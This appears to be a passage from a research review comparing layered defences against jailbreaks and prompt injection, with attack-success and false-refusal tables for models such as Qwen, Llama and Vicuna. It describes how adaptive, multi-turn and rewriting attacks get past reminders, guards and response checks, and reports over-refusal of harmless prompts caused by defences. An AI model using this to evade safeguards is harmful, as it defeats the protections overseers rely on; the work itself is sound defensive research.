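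The fixed test would also have misled a developer choosing a single prompt measure for Llama. Fixed prompts succeeded about as often against spotlighting (7.0%) as against the reminder (8.0%). With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting (31.3%) as against the reminder (16.3%). Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data, while a plain statement of a safety obligation is harder to argue against. They did not test this explanation, and on Qwen the two measures did not differ significantly under either kind of attack.

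The extra attempts could have helped the attacker by letting it learn from the replies or simply by giving it more chances. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the attack on Qwen for 100 behaviours, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

| Behaviours obtained out of 100 (Qwen) | No defence | Full stack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
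| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from the extra attempts. Reading the replies added 2 behaviours without a defence and 7 against the stack, and neither gain was statistically significant. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a real gain of several points against the stack. Still, making refusals less informative would probably help a developer little. Limiting the number of attempts would address the larger effect, although the experiment did not test this.

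When the researchers repeated the ordinary adaptive attack with a different random seed, the totals were again 72 and 48, but about a quarter of the individual behaviours changed outcome. The overall rate is therefore fairly stable, but which behaviours a stack protects varies from run to run.

Extra attempts still helped the attacker less than they would if every behaviour were equally easy to obtain. At the fixed-prompt rate of 9.7% per attempt, ten independent attempts against the stack on Qwen would succeed on 64% of behaviours, but the attacker succeeded on only 45%. On Llama, the figures are 34% and 12%. Apparently almost every attempt fails for some behaviours, while a few attempts are enough for others, which is the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described in software.

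The successful prompts were also quite specific to one model. Only 7% of those that defeated a defended Qwen worked when the researchers replayed them once against Llama behind the same defence.

### A gate that switched the hardening off

Bayoumi and colleagues had first built a different stack. A classifier scored each incoming prompt, and the system paraphrased and spotlighted only the prompts flagged as risky. They wanted ordinary users' requests to go straight to the model without any added text.

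The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts (39%), and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A cleared prompt was therefore about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. The gated design let through 26.3% of attacks on Qwen and 14.7% on Llama. Spotlighting every prompt, with no classifier, let through 20.3% and 7.0%.

The gate performed badly because a single mistake by the classifier removed the other layers. If m is the share of attacks that the gate clears, the overall success rate is

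P(success) = m·u + (1 − m)·h

where u is the success rate of cleared attacks against the undefended model and h is the success rate of flagged attacks against the hardened one. Better hardening lowers h but leaves m·u unchanged. In this case m was 0.39. If the cleared prompts had succeeded at Qwen's average undefended rate of 34%, they alone would have given an overall success rate of 13%. That is higher than the 9.7% of the final stack, even if the hardening had stopped every flagged prompt.

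This problem comes from using one layer's verdict to decide whether the others run. If a classifier instead blocked the prompts it flagged and everything it cleared still went through the hardening and the response check, an attack would have to get past all three layers. The perplexity filter described earlier would create the same weakness if a developer sent only the prompts it flagged to further defences.

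An adaptive attacker could exploit such a gate more than the fixed test suggests, because any prompt that looks harmless to the classifier skips the hardening. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped the gate before the adaptive test and accepted that every harmless request would also go through the hardening.

### Which layer refused harmless requests

The researchers measured false refusals on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

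| Defence | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Full stack | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The self-reminder causes most of the increase in false refusals on Llama. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences with its own experiments, found nearly the same false refusal rates on the same model and prompts, 8.0% without a defence and 22.0% with a self-reminder.

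The response check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Qwen refused 24 of the prompts even without any defence, so the hardening added about 9 of the 33 refusals that did not come from the check. On Llama the hardening added about 40. Bayoumi and colleagues' conclusion that the hardening causes most of the false refusals is therefore right for Llama but doubtful for Qwen.

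The check also seems more lenient on Llama. Of the answers to harmless prompts that reached it, it blocked 4 of 190 on Llama and 16 of 217 on Qwen. It also blocked a smaller share of harmful answers on Llama, although 18 harmful answers are too few to establish a difference. The same instruction to review a text for harm can thus produce a stricter or looser filter depending on the model.

The researchers also tested the stack on the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest. It refused 90.0% of them on Qwen and 98.0% on Llama, up from 88.5% and 96.5% without a defence. Neither change is significant, but the undefended models already refused most of these prompts, which left little room for improvement.

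Bayoumi and colleagues also compare the reduction in attack success with the increase in false refusals in the adaptive test. On Qwen, each extra percentage point of false refusals came with a reduction in attack success of 11.7 points with the reminder, 6.3 with spotlighting and 2.9 with the full stack. The figure for the reminder is based on only three additional refusals, so it could easily have been much lower. Llama shows no such decline, with reductions of 2.1 points for the reminder, 2.9 for spotlighting and 2.0 for the full stack.

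The extra computation is modest because the hardening only adds text, and the check only requires the model to reread its response and produce one word.

### What the experiment cannot settle

The main gap is that Bayoumi and colleagues never tested the response check on a model with no other defence. On Qwen, the check stopped 47% of the harmful answers that got past the hardening. If it would also have stopped 47% of the undefended model's harmful answers, the hardening did not affect its performance. If it would have stopped 70%, the answers that got past the hardening were harder for it to catch. Without the rate for the undefended model, nobody can calculate how correlated the two layers' failures are.

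*SoK* gives some idea of how well a response check works alone. In its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, which used 50 harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, the attacks succeeded on average 34.0% of the time with no defence, 6.4% with a self-reminder, and 5.3% with PARDEN, which has the model repeat its own response and uses the result to detect a jailbreak. PARDEN also refused 17.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts on Llama and half of them on another small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A response check can therefore match a reminder on Llama, but these figures cannot supply the result missing from the other experiment because the attacks and the check were different.

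Bayoumi and colleagues accept that using a single classifier to grade all the attacks could distort the absolute rates, but maintain that comparisons between conditions are safe. Comparisons can still be distorted if the classifier makes more mistakes on some kinds of response than on others. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) provides an example. Its simple rule-based grader put attack success at 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, while a language model grading the same responses put it at 17.2% and 18.4%. The rules failed to recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes, which accounted for much of the apparent gap between the models. The HarmBench classifier is far less crude, but it could still misjudge the cautious, partial answers that a hardened prompt may encourage.

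The results may also not carry over to larger models. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared safety instructions in the system prompt with runtime guardrails on AI agents. The instructions changed the benchmark score by only +0.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, +0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The guardrails improved every model's score, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. A strong model may already have learned most of what safety instructions contain, in which case a runtime check would be more useful. The benchmark tested the two measures separately, so it did not measure their combined effect.

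Ten attempts by a small attacking model are a mild test. Bayoumi and colleagues describe their attack success rates as lower bounds, since a determined attacker could make more attempts.

### Other prompt defences with a runtime check

Few other studies report what each part of such a stack contributes. The most complete is *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026). Its chatbot retrieves documents to answer questions, and the attacks are prompt injections in the user's message or in a document. The prompt-level layer labels each piece of text with its source and tells the model which sources it may take instructions from. This layer also scans retrieved documents for suspicious phrases, so it is partly a runtime check. A separate output audit checks the response.

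On average across three models, 71.4% of attacks succeeded against the undefended chatbots. The prompt-level layer alone reduced this to 51.8%, the audit alone to 38.6%, and the two together to 22.4%. These four figures allow us to compare the audit's effect with and without the prompt-level layer, which the experiment on Qwen and Llama did not. Alone, the audit stopped 46% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Behind the prompt-level layer, it stopped 57% of those that remained, so the earlier layer did not leave it with harder cases.

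This result should be treated with caution because the attacks were fixed and some of the paper's other figures conflict. Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.1% for an input filter alone but 4.8% for the full stack that contains the same filter, although an added layer cannot release a request that the filter has blocked. They also write that the combined effect of their three layers exceeds the sum of the individual effects, but their figures show individual reductions that add up to 79.6 points and a combined reduction of 60.1.

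A dedicated guard model may catch more than a model reviewing its own work. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that failed 45.75% of HarmBench tests with no system prompt. A system prompt with safety instructions cut failures to 7.0%, and adding the guard model Llama Guard 3 cut them to 1.75%. The guard removed three quarters of the remaining failures, while Qwen and Llama removed 47% and 33% by checking their own responses. But Llama Guard reads the user's prompt as well as the response, so some of its gain may have come from blocking requests before the model answered. The report has no result for the guard without the system prompt.

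*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) tested a similar combination on NVIDIA's research assistant, an AI agent that searches for sources and writes reports. Safety rules in the prompts and a small Qwen3Guard model together cut attack success from 24.0% to 3.7% across 2,200 harmful requests, but the separate contribution of each is unknown. In a separate trial against a few prompt injections, prompt rules alone roughly halved the average risk score, but every type of attack still succeeded at least once.

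The most striking result for a runtime check comes from a narrower task, protecting secrets in a system prompt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in Gemini 2.5 Pro's system prompt, turned off the model's built-in safety filters, and had an adaptive attacker try to extract the secrets. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Written security rules failed after 49 rounds, delimiters after 84, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt after 277. A filter that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, either alone or with the other defences.

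The filter had an advantage over a check for harmful content because the defender knew the exact text to look for. The scoring also favoured the filter, since the researchers counted leaks by searching the response for the same text. Both the filter and the score could therefore have missed a secret released in encoded form. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

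Deep and colleagues also ran the full stack without the response filter, which left the prompt measures and an input check. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks produced any leak, and none scored high enough to include a complete secret. Each defence had failed within 300 rounds when used alone, so combining them helped considerably even without a check on the response.

A response check can also add very little. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured output checks placed behind input checks, using only jailbreaks known to work on the target model. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 56.2% of them at the input and caught 3.1% of those misses at the output. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% and caught 13.7% of those misses. The paper's own system missed 13.7% and caught 15.9% of those misses. In the same test, AutoDefense, which checks only the output, caught 47.3% of all the jailbreaks. A likely reason for the low figures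 is that the moderation tool and Llama Guard each used the same classifier for both checks, and so tended to repeat their mistakes. A response check behind a hardened prompt can't repeat an earlier classifier's mistakes in this way, because the prompt does not classify anything.

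## Which combinations do best against a fixed set of attacks?

Guard models reduced attack success far more than safety text added to the prompt when Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and together, against the same attacks. Combinations with guards on both the prompt and the response cut attack success by about 95% or more, while no combination of prompt additions cut it by more than 31%.

### How the comparison worked

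Luo and Han sorted 19 published attacks into five families. All the attacks use single prompts and need no access to the target model's internals. Each family had a fixed number of queries per target behaviour, from 5 for simple templates to 80 for prompts written by another language model. An attack counted as successful on a behaviour if any of its attempts succeeded.

The researchers ran the attacks on six undefended models and kept five that worked. Adaptive uses a fixed template here, despite its name. DSN adds machine-optimised text to the request, and refusal suppression forbids the phrases models use to refuse. SequentialBreak hides the request in a series of harmless ones, and ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite and disguise it. The researchers dropped role-play personas because they worked less well than direct requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

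The defences covered three stages: input guards, input modifications and output guards. At each stage, Luo and Han first used a judge model to measure how much each defence or combination lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. They kept the four single defences that lowered quality the least, the four best pairs by the same measure, and so on. This step eliminated SmoothLLM, the voting method described earlier.

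They then tested the survivors on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that gave way to nearly every attack when undefended. Their main score is the average relative reduction in attack success,

R = (1/n) · Σ (ASRₐ − ASR′ₐ) / ASRₐ

where ASRₐ is the success rate of attack a without the defence, ASR′ₐ is the rate with it, and n is the number of attacks. A score of 80% means that a fifth of the original success remains.

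### Single defences

| Stage | Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Input guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Input guard | Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Input modification | Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Input modification | In-context defence | 12.1% | −1.5% |
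| Output guard | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Output guard | GuardReasoner | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Output guard | YuFeng-XGuard | 15.8% | −7.4% |

Two further input modifications, which add machine-optimised safety text to the prompt, removed only about 2% of attack success each.

The test put prompt additions at a disadvantage. Vicuna has little safety training for a reminder to reinforce, and the self-reminder cut attack success by only about 10% on that model, compared with 26% on GPT-3.5. The scoring also gives little weight to a defence that makes each attack attempt less likely to work. On Vicuna, the self-reminder lowered the success rate of the refusal suppression attack from 74% to 55% per attempt, but only from 94% to 82% over five attempts.

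The effect varies greatly between attacks, too. On GPT-3.5, the self-reminder cut DSN's success rate from 94% to 3% but SequentialBreak's only from 100% to 98%. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, found similar differences on newer models. On GPT-4.1-mini, in-context defence cut one attack's success rate from 63% to 12% but another's only from 98% to 94%. An average reduction therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers include. Yeo and colleagues also found that both defences made GPT-4.1-mini much less accurate on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy was 61.8% without them, and fell by 34 points with the self-reminder and 27 with in-context defence.

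### Guards with different and shared weaknesses

The perplexity filter complements Prompt Guard 2 well, though it looks like a poor choice on its own. It blocked nearly every DSN prompt and almost nothing else. Prompt Guard 2 blocked every prompt from Adaptive and refusal suppression, but DSN got past it for 60% of behaviours on Vicuna and 71% on GPT-3.5. Together, the two defences reduced attack success by 69.6%, more than the 63% expected if they failed independently.

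All four output guards handled SequentialBreak badly, so adding more of them did little to stop it. The best pair, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, removed 83.7% of attack success, and using all four removed only 87.6%. SequentialBreak still succeeded on about half of the behaviours and accounted for more than four fifths of the remaining attack success.

### The order of prompt defences

Luo and Han applied the self-reminder and in-context defence in both orders. In-context defence followed by the self-reminder reduced attack success by 30.5%, and the reverse order by 21.9%. If the two defences failed independently, the reduction would be about 28% in either order. The stronger order also lowered the quality of ordinary answers more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%.

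About two thirds of the difference comes from the Adaptive attack on GPT-3.5. It succeeded on 96% of behaviours against the self-reminder alone and on 99% against in-context defence alone. With both defences, it succeeded on 22% when in-context defence came first and on 78% when the reminder came first. On Vicuna, it succeeded almost every time in either order.

Position in the prompt may explain this. If each method adds its text around whatever it receives, the stronger order puts the example refusals inside the reminder, directly before the user's message, and the other order puts them outside the reminder. A developer could not have used Luo and Han's averages, or the separate results for the two methods, to predict which order would work better. A later section explains how, with other kinds of layers, the wrong order can do more than weaken the effect.

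### Do the stages multiply?

Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard together form an input pair that reduces attack success by 82.3%, leaving 17.7% of the original. The output pair of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard leaves 16.3%. If the two pairs failed independently, the stack would leave

0.177 × 0.163 ≈ 2.9%

of the original success. In the test it left 5.4%, nearly twice as much. Luo and Han do not make this calculation, and it is only approximate because it multiplies averages over five attacks and two models. It does not count the models' own refusals twice, since each figure is relative to the undefended rate.

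Multiplying the two pairs' success rates for each attack and then averaging gives 3.7%, so about a third of the gap comes from mixing attacks of different difficulty. Most of the rest comes from SequentialBreak. Against the two input guards, it succeeded on 19% of behaviours on Vicuna and 21% on GPT-3.5. Against the two output guards, it succeeded on 56% and 55%. If the pairs failed independently, it would succeed about 11% and 12% of the time against all four guards, but it actually succeeded 20% and 16% of the time. Nearly all the behaviours that got past the input guards still succeeded when the output guards were added.

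Two other features of the data make the comparison less exact. The adaptive and refusal suppression attacks had a few successes against the full stack, even though the input pair alone had stopped them completely. This must reflect some difference between the runs or in the grading. These successes account for 0.9 of the 5.4 points. Repeated attempts affect the comparison in the opposite direction because, as shown earlier, multiplying per-behaviour rates overstates how much independent layers would let through. The true prediction is therefore probably below 3.7%.

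The same calculation gives varied results for the other stacks.

| Stack | Attack success left if independent | Attack success left in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Input pair, self-reminder | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Self-reminder, output pair | 13.3% | 16.3% |
| Input pair, output pair | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Input pair, self-reminder, output pair | 2.4% | 3.3% |

Of the stacks Bayoumi and colleagues tested, the self-reminder with an output pair is the closest to a hardened prompt with a response check. Average attack success was 16.3% with or without the reminder. Adding the reminder cut DSN's success on GPT-3.5 from 11% to 2%, but Adaptive's success rose from 4% to 10% on Vicuna, and ReNeLLM's from 9% to 15% on GPT-3.5. With 100 behaviours per test, rises of this size could be chance. The reminder also increased the loss of answer quality from 7.4% to 9.2%.

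The reminder was more useful when the input pair was also in place. It reduced the attack success rate from 5.4% to 3.3%, mainly because SequentialBreak's success rate fell from 20% to 9% on Vicuna and from 16% to 6% on GPT-3.5.

Splitting guards between input and output stopped attacks about as well as putting them all at the input, and it harmed answer quality less. All four input guards together reduced attack success by 95.4%, slightly more than the 94.6% reduction from two input guards and two output guards. Answer quality fell by 11.5% with the four input guards and by 7.8% with the split.

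### Three recommended stacks

Luo and Han recommend one stack each for security, utility and efficiency. The security stack consists of the input pair, the self-reminder and three output guards: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. The utility stack is the input pair followed by the output pair. The efficiency stack uses only Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, both on the input.

| Stack | Reduction in attack success | Highest success of any one attack | Change in answer quality | Size of guards (parameters) | Added time per answer |
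|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | 7% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s |
| Utility | 94.6% | 20% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
| Efficiency | 86.7% | 57% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The average reduction understates the difference between the stacks, because a real attacker can choose the attack that works best. ReNeLLM still elicited 57% of behaviours from GPT-3.5 against the efficiency stack, while no attack exceeded 7% against the security stack.

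GuardReasoner accounts for most of the security stack's delay. Without it, the stack cut attack success by 96.7% and added no time. Answer quality was a point lower without GuardReasoner. Removing a guard shouldn't lower quality, because a guard can only block answers, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

The researchers then retested the three stacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer small models, with 200 target behaviours from HarmBench. They also measured false refusals on the harmless XSTest prompts. The undefended models refused none of these prompts. Each cell gives the GPT-5.4-mini figure first.

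| Stack | Reduction in attack success | Highest success of any one attack | Change in answer quality | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100.0% / 96.3% | 0% / 16.5% | +1.4% / −0.5% | 7.6% / 8.0% |
| Utility | 92.3% / 96.1% | 1% / 13% | −1.9% / −2.5% | 8.0% / 7.2% |
| Efficiency | 90.4% / 84.8% | 21.5% / 57% | −6.3% / −10.1% | 1.2% / 1.2% |

The results broadly carry over, but the relative score is misleading on GPT-5.4-mini. Without a defence, DSN succeeded on only 4 of the 200 behaviours, so one success against a stack counts as a quarter of the original rate. Across all five attacks, there were 3 successes against the utility stack and 44 against the efficiency stack, yet their scores are similar, at 92.3% and 90.4%.

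The efficiency stack caused the fewest false refusals on XSTest but the greatest loss of answer quality on ordinary requests. Luo and Han attribute the other stacks' false refusals to extreme borderline prompts, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. A developer whose users often ask sensitive questions might give those refusals more weight than the quality score does.

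### Why some defences combine better than others

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, propose an explanation for differences between combinations. They studied vision-language models, which read images as well as text, and looked only at defences that change the model or its input, not at separate guard models.

They asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse each request and calculated a refusal probability p from its answer. They then compared the probabilities with and without a defence δ. The mean shift, calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests, is

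mean shift = E[p(x; δ)] − E[p(x)]

where E is the average over requests x. The distance change measures whether the defence separates the two groups more clearly:

distance change = D(H_δ, B_δ) − D(H, B)

H and B are the distributions of refusal probabilities for harmful and harmless requests. The subscript δ marks the distributions with the defence in place, and D measures the distance between distributions.

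Safety reminders and safety training mostly raised the probability of refusal for both harmful and harmless queries, an effect Long and colleagues call safety shift. Rewriting the query, for instance by first having the model state the user's intention, tended to widen the gap in refusal probability between the two groups, which they call harmfulness discrimination. Adding random noise to the input had little of either effect.

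On this account, combining two defences that each produce a safety shift should make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Pairing one of them with a query rewrite should make it refuse more harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Long and colleagues call the first kind of pair "inter-mechanism" and the second "intra-mechanism", the reverse of what the prefixes normally mean, so the table uses "same effect" and "mixed" instead. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two test sets: MM-SafetyBench, which moves harmful words from the text into an image, and MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that look suspicious.

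| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Examples in the system prompt | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Stating the intention | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Reminder and examples (same effect) | 18% | 95% | 40% | 94% |
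| Examples and fine-tuning (same effect) | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Reminder and intention (mixed) | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

The results on MM-SafetyBench support the theory. The mixed pair refused three times as many harmful requests as the reminder alone and answered just as many harmless ones. On MOSSBench, however, the mixed pair did no better than fine-tuning alone. Long and colleagues also average the rates of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By that measure, examples with fine-tuning beat the mixed pair in three of four tests across two model sizes. Mixed pairs are therefore the better choice only for developers who place a high value on answering harmless requests.

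Some of these combinations block more harmful requests than they would if their effects were independent. On MM-SafetyBench, 94% of harmful requests got through with no defence, 85% with examples alone and 80% with fine-tuning alone. Independent effects would leave about 72%, but the pair left 40%. A possible reason is that the model refuses only when its inclination to refuse passes a threshold, so two defences that are each too weak to cause a refusal may cause one together. The same could be true of the two prompt defences that were nearly useless alone against Adaptive on GPT-3.5. A guard placed after the model does not add to the model's inclination to refuse, because it classifies requests or responses separately.

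Long and colleagues found the same two effects in three other vision-language models and in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal probabilities are an imperfect guide to behaviour, because models refused more often when asked to classify a request than when asked to answer it, and the rankings of defences in the two settings agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.59). The refusal rates in the table come from a search for phrases such as "I am sorry", which misses refusals phrased differently.

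### What the fixed tests leave out

Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against undefended models, so the set may omit attacks that exploit a particular defence. Attackers who revise their prompts can do much better, as they did against the stack on Qwen. Luo and Han also left out the strongest proprietary models, because almost no attack worked on them in trial runs.

Choosing the best configurations one stage at a time keeps the number of tests manageable, but it finds the best stack only if the stages do not affect one another. Luo and Han note that an input modification may change how an output guard performs, and that two configurations that look mediocre separately could make a stronger stack.

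The judge's errors matter more as fewer attacks succeed. The judge agreed with human graders on 90% of sampled responses from defended models, and even a few errors could change the ranking of stacks that differ by one or two points.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

All of these attacks put the whole request into one prompt. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful content over several messages, so no single message has to look dangerous.

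Protection against single-prompt attacks may not carry over to multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The method's developers had reported that a range of single-prompt attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded 54.2% of the time.

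Few studies have tested combinations in this setting. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a test system that can run several defences in sequence, but their published results cover only one defence at a time. Their strongest attack succeeded 79% to 86% of the time on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o against each of three defences, including a guard designed for conversations.

Many multi-turn attacks use a judge model to score each response and guide the next prompt. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the protected model's responses to mislead that judge while keeping their meaning. The researchers found that combining it with circuit breakers gave more protection than either alone. A human attacker who reads the responses would not need a judge's score, so the benefit may be limited to automated attacks.

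The fullest multi-turn test of combined checks comes from Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*. One check rates the current message from 1 to 5, another looks for escalation in the conversation so far, and a third assesses whether the model's last response could help an attacker. The system combines them in a risk score,

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αh² + βr²)

where R is the rating of the current message, h and r are the warnings from the history and the last response, and α and β are weights. The warnings count fully when the current message looks harmless and not at all when it already has the top rating. A medium score makes the model answer under added safety constraints, and a high score leads to a refusal.

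On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the combination kept the success rates of two multi-turn attacks between 0.2% and 4.0%. Two existing defences that examined each message separately kept one attack's success rate below 7%, but the other attack succeeded against them 17.5% to 86.2% of the time. In more than 70% of the attacks that the combination caught, the first refusal came at the second message or later, when the history check had earlier messages to examine.

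The system refused 12.4% of harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen, up from 9.6% without a defence, and 18.8% on Llama, up from 16.0%. These figures probably understate how often it would refuse harmless messages in long conversations. A long conversation has many more chances for a false alarm than the single prompts in XSTest, and after one refusal the system refuses every later message.

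## Do different layers miss the same attacks?

Language models used as judges often miss the same dangerous inputs, even when different companies built them. Some other pairs of layers have far fewer misses in common, at least until an attacker adapts to them. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven jailbreak defences with adaptive searches, and Yang tested written rules and language-model judges on a fixed set of actions by AI agents.

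### How strong is each layer?

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and 100 target behaviours. Most of their results come from Vicuna because its safety training is weak. If attacks almost never succeed against a model, there are too few misses to compare.

Four of the seven defences block prompts that score above a threshold. These are a likelihood filter, a token-anomaly test that looks for strange text without using a model, and two activation probes, one reading the network early in its processing and the other midway. The researchers set each defence's threshold so that it would block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The other three defences are a guard model that reads both the prompt and the response, a safety prompt that encourages the model to refuse, and a version of SmoothLLM that votes over four altered copies of the prompt.

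Each defence faced two fixed attacks and two adaptive ones. The fixed attacks were the plainly worded request and the same request with a string of machine-generated text added. One adaptive attack was an evolutionary search, which creates many variants of a prompt and keeps the best. The other, here called the rewriting search, uses a language model to read the reply and revise the prompt. The evolutionary search tried a median of 720 prompts per behaviour, and the rewriting search tried 24. The researchers ran everything three times, so each attack success rate in the table is based on 300 attempts.

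| Defence on Vicuna | Plain request | Added string | Evolutionary search | Rewriting search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Safety prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly test | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Voting over altered copies | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |
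| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Neither the likelihood filter nor the middle probe blocked any of the fluent prompts from the evolutionary search. The filter blocked every prompt that contained the added string, and the probe blocked 89% of the plainly worded requests.

The safety prompt more than halved the success rate of both fixed attacks but had no measurable effect on the evolutionary search. The extra percentage point in the table does not mean the safety prompt helped the attacker, because Alotaibi and Ahmed started every search against a defence from the prompts that had worked best on the undefended model. Those searches therefore had more time to find a successful prompt.

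The guard model looks like the only layer worth having against the evolutionary search, but it made little difference to what the rewriting search could obtain. The rewriting search got past the guard for 19% of behaviours with a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the other 81% of rewriting attempts failed, but 78% failed with no defence at all. They think the guard detects the evolutionary prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the rewriting model rephrases the request itself until it looks harmless.

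The safety prompt did best against the rewriting search, with an attack success rate of 7%. A developer who tested only with the evolutionary search would keep the guard and drop the safety prompt, while one who tested only with the rewriting search might do the opposite. The two layers seem to have the complementary strengths that Littlewood and Strigini recommend. This conclusion is only tentative, because a rewriting search with a larger budget might also defeat the safety prompt, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack a stack of just these two layers.

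### Two attacks on an undefended model

To find out whether the layers fail on the same behaviours, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated φ for each pair under the evolutionary search. For the 15 pairs that do not include the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these figures suggest that the layers share many weaknesses.

The researchers then made the same calculation for the three runs of the search against undefended Vicuna. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and the correlations between them were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Some behaviours are easier to obtain from Vicuna than others, so separate runs tend to succeed on the same ones. Shared weaknesses between defences cannot explain this agreement, since there was no defence.

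Five of the 15 pairs scored above 0.620, and the highest exceeded it by only 0.026. The three baseline scores differ by up to 0.094, and the 95% confidence interval for a pair is typically 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the score of any pair of defences from that of two attacks on an undefended model.

This does not show that the layers fail independently, which would put φ near 0. Even two identical layers attacked separately would score well below 1 in this experiment, because the search succeeds on somewhat different behaviours each time. A φ of about 0.62 means that the two layers' failures overlap about as much as those from separate attacks on the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no overlap above that level. Higher overlap would have suggested a weakness specific to the two mechanisms.

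For most pairs, the result was almost inevitable because five of the six layers other than the guard left attack success roughly unchanged. Attacking any two of these five is much like attacking the undefended model twice, and their ten pairs scored between 0.58 and 0.65. Voting was the only one of the six that clearly reduced attack success, and its pairs with the other five scored lower, between 0.49 and 0.55. The experiment provides little evidence about pairs in which both layers work well.

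The six pairs that include the guard scored between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low correlations are not evidence of independence either. A layer that misses 3% of behaviours and one that misses 72% can have a correlation of at most about 0.11, by the φ_max formula given earlier. The guard and the likelihood filter scored 0.11, so apparently every behaviour that got past the guard also got past the filter. With about three such behaviours per run, this could easily be chance.

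### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect of difficulty in two ways, first by adjusting for how often undefended Vicuna produced each behaviour. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. Difficulty may also explain some of the remainder, because three runs give only a rough measure of how easy a behaviour is to obtain.

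They also fitted a statistical model to all the results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α_d + u_i

P is the probability that the attack obtains behaviour i despite defence d. α_d measures how weak the defence is, and u_i measures how easy the behaviour is to obtain under any defence. In this model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of software failures, the layers' failures are correlated only because some behaviours are easier to obtain than others. The model predicts an average correlation of 0.487, which is 83% of the observed figure.

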